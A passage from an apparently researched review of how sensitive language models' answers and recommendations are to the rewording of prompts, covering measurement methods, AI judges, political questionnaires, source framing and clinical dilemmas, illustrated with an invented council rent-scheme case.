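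When sensitivity is measured as the drop in agreement between repeated and reworded instructions, a model can score well because it is unreliable. In the coherence task, Llama 3 8B always gave the same rating when Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated the instruction, but only 66.8% of the time when they reworded it. For one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figures were 63.0% and 62.8%. Rewording lowered agreement by 33.2 points for Llama and 0.2 for DeepSeek, yet after rewording a user would have got a different rating about 33% of the time from Llama and 37% of the time from DeepSeek.

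The team doesn't interpret results where repeat agreement is below 90%. This rule slightly increases its largest finding, an average loss of 18.1 points on coherence, which would be 15.8 without the rule. Both kinds of instability matter to a council, so an auditor should report how often repeats of the same wording disagree, alongside the excess disagreement between different wordings.

### Why headline figures differ

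The five rates in the rent case can support very different conclusions. In the table, $a_k$ is the answer from one run of wording $k$, wording 1 is the original question, $\bar p_c$ is the rate of category $c$ averaged over all wordings, and $C$ is the number of categories.

| Measure | Formula | Rent case |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate against the original | average over $k>1$ of $\Pr(a_k\neq a_1)$ | 34% |
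| Pairwise disagreement | average over $j<k$ of $\Pr(a_j\neq a_k)$ | 40.2% |
| Any paraphrase flips | $\Pr(a_k\neq a_1 \text{ for at least one } k)$ | 82% |
| Sensitivity (Errica and colleagues) | $-\sum_c \bar p_c\ln\bar p_c\,/\ln C$ | 0.83 |
| Maximum minus minimum | $\max_k p_k-\min_k p_k$ | 0.5 |
| Excess disagreement | average over $j<k$ of $(p_j-p_k)^2$ | 8.6 points |

The flip rate depends on which wording the auditor treats as the original. It is 34% for "Should the council extend" and 56.5% for "Is it advisable". Pairwise disagreement avoids this choice, but both measures include disagreement that would have occurred without any rewording.

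*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared the two approaches on 500 questions about chest X-rays. The results correlated at 0.94, and both approaches ranked the models in the same order. Sadanandan and Behzadan prefer comparison with an original because hospitals may have a standard question. A council where each officer writes their own version of the question has no such standard, so pairwise disagreement suits it better.

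Asking whether any paraphrase flips the answer produces the most alarming figures. If each of ten paraphrases has a 5% chance of flipping the answer, and the flips are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40.$$

An auditor can therefore raise the figure by writing more paraphrases. The real figure may be lower than this calculation suggests, because flips are rarely independent: some questions flip often and others hardly ever. Variation between repeat runs also inflates the figure. If the auditor in the rent case asked the original question four more times with the same wording, there would be a 41% chance that at least one answer differed from the first.

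Published work doesn't always distinguish between these measures. Sadanandan and Behzadan define a flip as a change under at least one paraphrase, but they describe the figures in their main results table as flip rates per paraphrase.

The sensitivity score from Errica and colleagues is a normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread across the categories. It is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if all categories are equally common. The score is calculated from the answer distribution averaged over all wordings, so it doesn't separate disagreement between wordings from disagreement within them. If every wording produced "extend" at a rate of 0.74, the wording would have no effect, but the score would still be 0.83. Errica and colleagues limit this problem by working at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The score also falls from 0.83 to 0.52 if the auditor adds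 a third category, "uncertain", that the model never uses.

Their second measure, consistency, compares two cases that have the same correct answer. It is

$$1-\tfrac12\sum_c\lvert \bar p_c-\bar p'_c\rvert,$$

where $\bar p_c$ and $\bar p'_c$ are the average rates for the two cases. If the council ought to extend both the rent scheme and a second scheme, and the model recommends this at average rates of 0.74 and 0.54, consistency is 0.8. The measure can show that rewording causes the same mistakes across similar cases. But it needs a known correct answer, which the rent question doesn't have, and a model that guesses at random in every case would score close to 1.

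The Syntactic Framing Fragility audit measured sensitivity as the maximum rate minus the minimum, which depends only on the two most extreme wordings. In the rent case, this difference would be 0.5 whether one wording or four had a rate of 0.4. Chance alone also produces a difference. If four wordings had the same true rate of 0.5 and each were run 30 times, as in the audit, the standard error of each observed rate would be $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/30}\approx0.091$. The expected gap between the highest and lowest rates would be about 2.06 standard errors, or 0.19. With ten wordings, it would be 0.28. These chance gaps are well below the audit's average of 0.52, but a score of 0.2 for a single model and scenario could easily be chance.

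A good score on any of these measures may also mean that the model's answers don't depend on the evidence. On questions about whether a finding was present, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a flip rate of 9.4% for MedGemma-27B and 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma model. When they replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the larger model still gave the same answer to 85% of these questions, and the smaller one to 66%. The council's auditor could run a similar check by removing the briefing paper.

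### Measuring overlap between lists

Officers may also ask for a list, such as measures that would help the 600 households if the scheme ended. The usual measure for two lists $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of different items on the two lists together:

$$J=\frac{\lvert A\cap B\rvert}{\lvert A\cup B\rvert}.$$

Two lists of five measures that share three have a Jaccard index of 3/7, or 0.43. The index ignores order, so it misses a change in which recommendation comes first. It is also lower when the lists differ in length, so a list of five contained in a list of twenty scores only 0.25. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared items by the length of the shorter list, which gives 1 in this case but does not reflect the fifteen additional items.

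In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) applied the index to product recommendations. They asked GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search, questions such as which customer-management software is best. A brand counted as recommended only if two AI judges agreed that it was.

| Comparison | Average Jaccard index |
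|---|---|
| Same prompt, same model | 0.50 to 0.61 |
| Same prompt, different company's model | 0.33 |
| Cosmetic rewording, such as "best" to "top" | 0.29 |
| Added constraint, such as a country or type of buyer | 0.14 |

Two lists of equal length with an index of 0.29 share about 45% of their items, compared with 67% to 76% for repeat runs. The 95% interval for cosmetic rewording is 0.22 to 0.36, well below the baseline. More reasoning effort changed the overlap between paraphrases by no more than 0.05. The drop in overlap for added constraints does not indicate a fault, because a buyer in Germany may need different software from one in Britain.

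Even identical prompts produced quite different lists in the study, which shows why repeat runs are essential. But the baseline comes from 50 prompts and the paraphrase results from about 20 others, so some of the gap may reflect the choice of questions. One of the cosmetic pairs is "compare top CRM tools" and "which CRM should I use", but the second invites a single name, and a list of one brand can't score above 0.2 against a list of five. The authors work for Unusual, a company that publishes research on AI recommendations, and they criticise brand-tracking tools that other companies sell.

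If an auditor pools several runs into one list, the baseline should also come from pooled lists. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026), a companion study, splits ten runs of a prompt into two halves, pools each half into a list, and uses the agreement between the two lists as its baseline. But it applies this baseline to lists that each pool all ten runs. Lists that pool fewer runs tend to vary more, so the baseline agreement is probably too low.

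A model that gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt may still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) asked three models to choose 20 genes from a table of statistics. In a borderline version of the task, each model returned the same genes in all ten runs. When Riasat worded a similar request in two ways, the overlap between the two resulting lists was 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.74 for ChatGPT and 0.08 for Gemini 3. One wording emphasized statistical significance and the other effect size, so some of the change may be a reasonable response to framing. Claude's consistency was also of little use, because its list in the borderline task shared no genes with the correct one.

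### "Uncertain" answers and refusals

An auditor who drops "uncertain" answers can hide a real effect. Suppose one wording yields "extend" 90% of the time and "uncertain" 10% of the time, while another yields each answer half the time. If the auditor drops the "uncertain" answers, both wordings appear to yield "extend" every time. Counting "uncertain" as a separate category gives an excess disagreement of 16 points. A committee would want to know about this difference, since "extend" and "the evidence doesn't settle it" are different advice.

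Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded refusals, off-topic replies, and hedged answers such as "cannot determine". These made up 3.2% to 8.7% of responses, depending on the model. Their flip rates therefore cover only changes between a clear yes and a clear no.

Bellibatlu and colleagues count refusals separately from answers that their software couldn't read. A refusal is something the model did, and an officer would notice it. An unreadable answer may only mean that the model used the wrong format. The distinction can matter a lot, as on one task where a Claude Sonnet model refused 25% of requests and gave malformed answers to another 22%.

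If many answers are unreadable, an auditor can calculate the result twice, once without them and once counting each as a flip. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did this for Gemini 3 Flash in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* The excess flip rate was 7.6 points without the unreadable answers and 26.6 points with them counted as flips.

### Intervals

Suppose the auditor moves on from the rent scheme and tests 100 past decisions, with five wordings of each and ten runs per wording. This produces 5,000 answers. Answers about the same decision tend to resemble each other, so treating all 5,000 as independent would make the interval far too narrow.

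The usual solution is to resample by scenario. A program draws 100 scenarios at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all 50 answers for each scenario drawn and calculates the excess disagreement. It repeats this process thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. Bellibatlu and colleagues used 2,000 draws, and Weng and colleagues used 10,000.

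Scenarios can also be related. The 250 items in one JudgeSense task come from only 50 topics. Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, and seven of the 25 judges came from one company. Allowing for this made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. Even a large study may lack the precision to judge individual models. Of the 87 results that Bellibatlu and colleagues considered interpretable, 36 were too imprecise to detect an effect of the size they showed.

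The rent case is a single scenario, so the auditor can't resample scenarios. The auditor can still resample the runs within each wording, but the resulting interval applies only to those five wordings, and an officer might use a different one.

### When a model scores the advice

Auditors are likely to use an AI judge to sort thousands of free-text answers, because sorting them by hand is slow. The judge's labels may depend on how its instructions are worded. Bellibatlu and colleagues found average losses of 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. After they accounted for some models being related, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above their 2-point threshold.

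No independent person or model checked that the 40 pairs of instructions behind these figures were equivalent. This matters because the team had to withdraw an earlier version of the benchmark in which one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers and inflated the disagreement for every judge.

Weng and colleagues checked equivalence more strictly. Their judges read a record of what an AI agent did and a written safety policy, then labelled the behaviour safe or unsafe. The team reworded the policy, and three annotators had to agree unanimously that the new version kept its force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and threshold. The excess flip rate for a type of rewrite $T$ is

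$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}(T)=P_{\text{flip}}(T)-P_{\text{jitter}},$$

where $P_{\text{flip}}(T)$ is the share of verdicts that change after the rewrite and $P_{\text{jitter}}$ the share of disagreements between repeats of the same prompt.

| Judge | Repeat-run disagreement | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
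| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points |

The excess for the two GPT models was not statistically significant. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect on DeepSeek, at 9.1 points. A council could easily make the same edit to its eligibility rules.

The baseline in this study may be too high. The authors define the reference verdict for each case as the majority of three repeats, but they calculate repeat-run disagreement by comparing single runs with each other. A single run differs less often from a majority than from another single run (12% versus 18% of the time for a verdict that comes up in 90% of runs). If the authors compared the rewrites with the majority, they subtracted too much, and the real effects are larger, particularly for noisy judges such as the GPT models.

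If the auditor gives the judge the same instruction for every officer's wording, differences in that instruction can't cause false flips, but the judge's sorting errors can still distort the result. Random errors make the effect look smaller. If the judge puts 10% of answers in the wrong category, for example, the 8.6 points in the rent case shrink to 5.5. Errors that depend on style can make an effect appear where there is none. The "D'you reckon" wording may prompt chattier answers, which a judge could label "uncertain" even when the advice is the same. The auditor can guard against both kinds of error by hiding the officer's question from the judge, scoring the answers with a second model and having people label a sample.

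### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much reported sensitivity comes from scoring methods rather than from the models. Some tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options (log-likelihood scoring) instead of having it write an answer. Others search the model's written answer for an exact string. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong when a new prompt leads the model to express it differently.

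The team tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when an AI judge decided whether the written answers were right. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

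Another experiment supports their argument. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight small open models to label 4,000 news articles and return the result in JSON, a structured data format. With the original instruction, 98.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's outputs contained valid JSON. With one paraphrase, only 31.2% did, although the model mostly chose the same labels. Counting unreadable outputs as changed answers would have made its labelling look much less consistent than it was. Formatting failures don't explain the results for every model, because Olmo-3-7B's labels also agreed relatively poorly across wordings.

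Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that replacing a rigid scorer with an AI judge doesn't establish how stable the judge is. Their judges choose from a few fixed labels, so loose matching can't explain the results. Weng and colleagues accept the warning about scoring. They use rewrites that people have certified as equivalent, and count only flips beyond the rate that occurs when the same wording is run again. They still find an effect in three of their five judges.

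Hua and colleagues' human check is consistent with some real sensitivity to wording. Annotators marked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and for 73% of the questions the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the result. If flips were independent, a flip chance of about 3% per template would be enough to produce that figure. The share of questions with unchanged results was 88% for short factual questions and only 52% for very hard science questions. The study's main measure, the variation in average accuracy, also misses changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

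These benchmarks have correct answers, which probably makes a capable model more consistent across wordings. The rent question has no correct answer, so its answers can't be scored for accuracy, but the warning about scoring still applies. If one answer recommends extending the scheme "for a year while the new homes are built" and another recommends "phasing it out over twelve months", a judge may record a flip, and someone has to read both answers to see whether the advice differs.

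## Do AI recommendations on public policy change when the question is reworded?

AI recommendations on public policy sometimes change when the question is reworded. When researchers put one-line policy questions to models in several wordings, the steadier models give their usual answer about nine times in ten. Hardly anyone has tested how rewording affects the advice officials get when they make a different kind of request, pasting in a briefing paper and asking what to do.

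### Yes-or-no questions

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) ran the most direct test in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*. They had a small OpenAI model write 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work culture and education, with five paraphrases of each. Five other models then answered every version with "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at a temperature of 0. They measured consistency as the share of a question's paraphrases that got the model's most common answer. It averaged about 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, slightly less for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lower still for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

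A rate of 90% still means an average of one odd answer for every two questions. If no question had more than one odd answer, the model changed its answer on half of the questions. Two officers who used different paraphrases of the same question would get different answers between 13% and 20% of the time, depending on how the odd answers are spread across questions.

Alhetelah and Ahmad also compared each model's answers to the original questions with its answers to the paraphrases, using kappa to correct for chance agreement. Claude scored 0.67, Gemini and DeepSeek 0.64, and Llama and GPT-3.5 0.31. They interpret the low scores as greater sensitivity to wording, but a model that gives nearly every question the same answer also gets a low kappa. If a model answers "yes" to 90% of questions, its original and paraphrased answers will match 82% of the time by chance, so 88% agreement gives a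 kappa of 0.33. With the same agreement, a model that splits its answers evenly would score 0.76. GPT-3.5 and Llama gave the same answer as each other on 93% of all prompts, which would be likely if both nearly always answered "yes".

Some flips may also have been reasonable. One author checked all the paraphrases and found that about 7% needed minor changes, but the paper's example includes both "Should governments eliminate tuition fees for university-level education?" and "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?" Someone who wants to keep fees and give grants to poorer students could answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second.

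The paper concludes that training methods and reasoning contribute more to robustness than size does, but its data can't establish this because it gives a size for only one of the five models. The study also didn't repeat identical prompts, so server noise could have caused a few of the flips. The averages combine all four subjects, so they don't show whether the models were more or less robust on public policy than on the other three.

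Some changes of wording push answers in a predictable direction. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested open and commercial models on yes/no questions, replacing words with synonyms or antonyms and adding mild or strong phrases that invite agreement. Many models became more likely to answer "yes" when the question invited agreement, and antonyms were especially likely to cause inconsistent answers. In the invented rent case, an officer might write, "The council should extend the scheme, shouldn't it?" A colleague might ask, "Should the council end the scheme?" A model that answered "yes" to the officer would have to answer "no" to the colleague to be consistent.

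A leading phrase can push a model towards "yes" whichever answer it tends to favour at the start. Braun found that models lean towards "no", but changing "do you agree" to "don't you agree" weakened that lean without removing it. Braun's finding therefore need not contradict the tendency to say "yes".

A leading question also reveals the officer's view to the model, so it isn't a pure paraphrase. Leading questions are still a realistic risk, because officers who already favour a scheme may ask them without noticing. An early version of *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2025) used a general question-answering dataset, so the results show how models respond to phrasing in general. The effect on policy questions could be larger or smaller.

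### The dispute over political questionnaires

Much of the earlier evidence comes from studies of whether models lean left or right. Researchers gave models questionnaires designed for people, and in 2024 several teams examined whether the results changed when the questions were reworded.

Haller, Vamvas and Jäger reworded statements from the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale. Some paraphrases caused large swings in the models' answers and even turned agreement into disagreement, according to *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026). Röttger and colleagues found that answers to the same quiz depended on how the prompt told the model to keep to the listed options. The models' positions also changed when they could answer freely, according to a review of this work in *Robustness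 of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026).

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), Moore and colleagues tested models including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, some of them in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Their results were more reassuring. According to Vasilyev's summary, the models were fairly consistent across paraphrases, answer formats and languages, but less consistent on controversial topics.

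Ceron and colleagues used statements from voting advice applications, the websites that match voters with parties. Huang and colleagues report that larger models were more robust than smaller ones, but rewording still affected them. Reversing the meaning, with a negation or an opposite, reduced robustness the most.

These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. A model can be consistent on average and still change its answer when particular statements are reworded, and a council would most want advice on the controversial ones. Röttger and colleagues' result is mainly about the form of the answer, which is a separate problem from the wording of the question.

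Huang and colleagues took the question further by testing one grammatical change at a time on the 239 statements that Ceron and colleagues had collected. One statement is that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry. Four of the rewrites keep the meaning:

- the passive voice
- an opening such as "It is the vaccination certificate that..."
- an opening such as "What the organizers of events should be able to request is..."
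- a verb phrase such as "make a request for" in place of "request"

The other two rewrites reverse the meaning, using "not" or an opposite such as "unable". Four small open models each rated their agreement with every version from 1 to 7, 30 times per version, at a temperature of 0.8. A flip is a change between clear agreement and clear disagreement, after allowing for the reversed meanings. The last two columns show the typical difference between two ratings, calculated from the published variances for the four rewrites that keep the meaning.

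| Model | Flip rate, lowest to highest of the six rewrites | Difference due to rewording | Difference between repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.5% to 27.0% | 0.6 to 1.2 points | 0.3 to 0.4 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% to 19.0% | 0.5 to 0.9 points | 0.2 to 0.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% to 23.0% | 0.6 to 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% to 14.3% | 0.3 to 0.6 points | 0.3 points |

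Reversals again produced the highest flip rates. The phrase "Make a request for" made almost no difference, while the two unusual openings and the passive had a larger effect. The subject of the statement mattered more than its wording. For Gemma 3 4B, two different statements typically differed by more than 2 points.

The larger models' lower flip rates probably make them look steadier than they are. Huang and colleagues counted a flip only if the model took a clear side on both versions. Qwen3 14B took a clear side on only 40% to 56% of statements, depending on the rewrite, so the flip rate leaves out about half of its answers. The rate also misses changes from clear agreement to a neutral rating.

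This later work settled some of the dispute. Huang and colleagues measured sampling noise separately and found that most plain rewrites had a larger effect, so noise can't explain all the instability. Larger models are steadier but still sensitive to rewording. Huang and colleagues report that Rupprecht and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2026 with questions from the World Values Survey, where every model remained sensitive to paraphrases and to the order of the answer options.

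It is less clear how well the questionnaire results apply to policy advice. The questionnaires test whether a model agrees with a general statement, whereas a council asks about a particular scheme with a price and a deadline. Vasilyev cites a 2026 study by Barmettler in which models' abstract positions did not predict how they voted on concrete referendums. A model that responds consistently to rewordings of "The state should help people with their rent" could therefore still change its advice on whether to spend £1.8 million on the scheme when that question is reworded.

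### Free-form advice in a military crisis

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) used a task closer to a real request for advice. They gave models a briefing on a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked them to recommend, in their own words, a course of action for the American president.

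Free-form answers are harder to compare than a "yes" and a "no". The researchers used software that matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context, and turned the result into an inconsistency score. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated texts score about 1. To calibrate the scale, they altered a separate set of answers in known ways. Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, restructuring sentences gave 0.17 and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in substance.

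Identical prompts often produced quite different plans at a temperature of 1. In one answer, GPT-4 recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops to the disputed territory for now. In another, it recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese maritime militia. This pair scored 0.73.

To test rewording, the authors wrote two equivalent alternatives to every bullet point in the briefing, then assembled 20 versions by choosing one of the three wordings at random for each point. Four OpenAI models answered each version once at a temperature of 0, so almost all of the variation in their answers came from the wording. The answers differed more than one would expect if the versions had the same meaning.

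The authors write in their abstract that equivalent rewordings can cause more inconsistency than temperature sampling in most of the models. In their detailed results, however, plain rewording caused only about as much inconsistency as repeating the same prompt at a temperature of 0.2, and in GPT-4 it caused less. Repeating the prompt at a temperature of 1, the default for these models at the time, caused far more. An official using such a model at its default setting would therefore have seen its answers vary more by chance than because of rewording.

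The larger effects came from a second test, which changed the crisis, the country taking the decision and the model's role rather than paraphrasing the question. In most of the models, these changes produced about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8. The authors assumed that all versions called for the same decision, but they acknowledged that what a model knows about one conflict might reasonably affect its advice.

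The score also doesn't measure how often a recommendation flipped, since two memos can share most of their text and still differ on whether to send ships.

When the researchers added a specific incident, in which an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties, each model's repeated answers became more alike. The researchers suggest that a narrower question leaves fewer reasonable responses. If so, "Should the council extend the scheme?" ought to get steadier advice than "What should the council do about rents?" But they repeated identical prompts in this part of the study, so the result doesn't show that narrower questions also reduce sensitivity to wording.

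### A different reader or a different source

The AlgorithmWatch tests by Oliver Marsh and Michele Loi used policy questions much like those officials might ask, and the answers changed markedly. But Marsh and Loi added or altered context, so the tests don't show whether rewording alone changes the answers.

In the test with two emails about AI regulation, the model gave opposite answers about which position the evidence best supported, depending on which politician it was writing to. The full prompt makes this a little less surprising, because it described two stakeholders who wanted help "sharpening their testimony" and instructed the model to be "maximally helpful to this recipient". The instructions also referred to both emails, so the model may have seen both when it wrote its assessments.

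In the other test, the model rated the strength of an argument for using nuclear power to fight climate change. It gave the argument 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt named the source as KOF, an economic research institute at the university ETH Zurich, but 0.58 when the named source was the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model explained that such a stance was "highly implausible" for the foundation. AlgorithmWatch points out that many people would instead trust an argument more if it had persuaded a likely opponent.

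Marsh and Loi describe their tests as small in scale. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) gives more detail on the method. Loi ran 26 exploratory evaluations with German and Swiss political sources, using Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o. In each evaluation, the model rated an argument without a source, then rated the same text again under a series of named sources. In eight of the evaluations, the rating stayed the same whichever source was named.

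When ratings did move, the models' explanations followed no single rule. Attributing an argument to a politician who would be expected to oppose it lowered the rating in one run and raised it in another. The rating of an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on government borrowing fell from 0.65 to 0.60 when the source was the Social Democrat Saskia Esken. The explanation given was that the view didn't fit her party. The rating of an argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the source was Christian Lindner, a liberal known for fiscal restraint. In that run, the explanation was that his apparent change of mind made the case look stronger.

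In the exploratory runs, the model usually rated all the versions in a single conversation, so it could see its earlier scores and may have reacted to the contrast between sources. Loi acknowledges this serious weakness and therefore ran a larger study, *The Argument and the Letterhead*, with a separate request for each rating and a design registered in advance. It collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and from one automated evaluator.

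The effect persisted in some newer models. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average score of 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an American anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans, a conservative student organisation. A civil-rights argument scored 0.74 when attributed to CODEPINK and 0.72 when attributed to the College Republicans, so the gap depended on which argument the organisation was said to have made. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed similar effects in some German and Swiss comparisons. In GPT-4o and the automated evaluator, the effects were smaller than the study's reference point.

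A larger study also found that models' judgments changed with the named source. For *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements from four models and varied the stated author. Loi describes an extreme case in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China".

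Loi argues that models should not ignore sources. Officials can't verify every claim themselves, so who makes a claim, and what they risk by making it, can be evidence. But some models rate the argument itself lower because they doubt the source would make it. In the invented rent case, a model might reasonably be more cautious about an eviction figure from a tenants' union than about one from the courts, but it shouldn't rate the logic of the same argument as weaker because a landlords' association is making it.

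### Judgments of real policies

Vasilyev found much more stability, but in a study that kept the wording fixed. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, five chatbot configurations (Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two settings of Claude Opus 5) judged 40 actions by recent American presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms, producing 16,500 judgments in total. They rated each presidential action's long-term effect on the United States from −5 to +5.

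When two different configurations judged the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs 4.3% of the time, ranging from 1.3% to 7.3% depending on which two were compared. Two runs of the same configuration had opposite signs less than 1% of the time for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini.

Some cases were more contested than the average suggests. Across all configurations and days, the expansion of parole and asylum admissions got a positive score in 54% of responses, a negative one in 29% and zero in 17%. Two of these responses picked at random would have opposite signs 31% of the time. A change from a positive score to zero doesn't count as an opposite sign. The 15 reforms can't contribute to the 4.3%, because they were scored from 1 to 5.

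The study does include one change that should be irrelevant, the order of the items. The order was the same in both runs on a given day but changed from one day to the next. Scores for presidential actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between runs on the same day. Vasilyev thinks the new order is the most likely cause, because one more day of news can hardly change the judgment of a policy that is months or years old, but the study's design can't fully separate the two effects. The shift is small on an eleven-point scale, though it could change the sign of a score close to zero.

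Vasilyev used one English prompt for each set of items and notes that the study did not test the effect of wording. The 4.3% therefore measures how often chatbots disagree on the same question, and it is not evidence that rewording has little effect. The repeat-run figures may be more useful, because a later test that rewords the same items could use them as a baseline.

Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, used even more realistic material, asking six models for the most likely official justification of each of 15 Romanian legislative changes. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, scoring above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the real justifications. The models did well on standard types of law but tended to invent plausible reasons for politically unusual ones. Each model answered the same fixed prompt five times for each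 change, so this study also doesn't show what another wording would have produced.

### How much of this applies to policy advice?

The studies that reworded questions and the studies that used real policies or recent models hardly overlap.

| Study | What the models judged | What changed | Most recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhetelah and Ahmad | One-line opinion questions | Wording | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
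| Huang and colleagues | One-line policy statements | Wording, including reversals | Small versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | A fictional crisis briefing | Wording, then the crisis, country and role | GPT-4o |
| Loi (preregistered study) | Short policy arguments | The named source | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Vasilyev | Real policies and hypothetical reforms | Chatbot, day and order of items | Claude Opus 5, Gemini Flash 3.6 |
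| Lucau and Voicu | Real legislative changes | Nothing, apart from the choice of model | GPT-5 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 |

None of these studies gave a recent large model a realistic policy briefing, reworded the request in ways that people had checked, and compared the result with repeat runs. So there is no trustworthy flip rate for a question like the rent scheme one. Alhetelah and Ahmad's results imply a rate of 13% to 20%, which is probably the nearest figure, but it comes from older models, one-line questions and paraphrases that sometimes changed the meaning.

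Newer models may well be less sensitive to rewording. Li and colleagues tested Kimi K3 and other recent models and found that rewording hardly changed the overall totals, though the test scenarios were short and had two fixed options.

A briefing paper could make a model's advice either steadier or less steady than a one-line question would. Its facts and figures stay the same however the officer phrases the request, and the question becomes a small part of the prompt. But officials are most likely to ask for advice when the arguments are finely balanced. If a model is almost equally likely to recommend extending the scheme and ending it, a slight effect from the wording can change which it recommends more often. Moore and colleagues found that models were less consistent on controversial topics, which fits this, but nobody has compared the same policy question with and without a briefing.

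Such a test would not need a correct answer. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) describes three changes that a second model can make to a request for a recommendation:

- It swaps the positions of the two options.
- It inverts the question so that the answer should reverse, for example by replacing "better" with "worse".
- It replaces one word of the context with a very close synonym. Software then measures how close the two words are in meaning, and the model has to try again if they are too far apart.

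In the invented case, the auditor could ask whether it is better to extend or end the scheme, then reverse the order of the two options, and then ask which would be worse. Real officers' questions vary more widely than this, so the auditor would also need to collect wordings from the officers.

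## How much does rewording matter in medicine, finance and law?

Plain rewording usually has little effect on recent models' recommendations, but changing what a description emphasises has a much larger effect. The evidence is better in medicine, finance and law than in public policy because several studies in these fields compared reworded prompts with repeat runs or with plain paraphrases. A few tests found very large effects, mostly in older or smaller models.

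### Clinical dilemmas

The most reassuring result comes from *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), which studies how models weigh the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, possible harm and fairness to others. It uses VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas in which a doctor could reasonably recommend either of two options. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain, and the parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue. The model must recommend either continuing intensive care or removing the breathing tube and giving comfort care.

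To test the effect of wording, the team separated the neutral background of each case from the phrases that expressed its values, such as the parents' wishes. It wrote ten rewordings of each phrase at five levels, from changing a fifth of the words to changing all of them. It then put each rewording back into the case without changing anything else and ran each version ten times at a temperature of 1. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

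A run counted as a flip if the model's choice differed from its usual choice on the original case. The average flip rate stayed below 9% at every level of rewording, compared with 3% when the team reran the original cases. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.58). Heavier rewording caused slightly more flips, but its intensity explained less than 0.3% of the variation.

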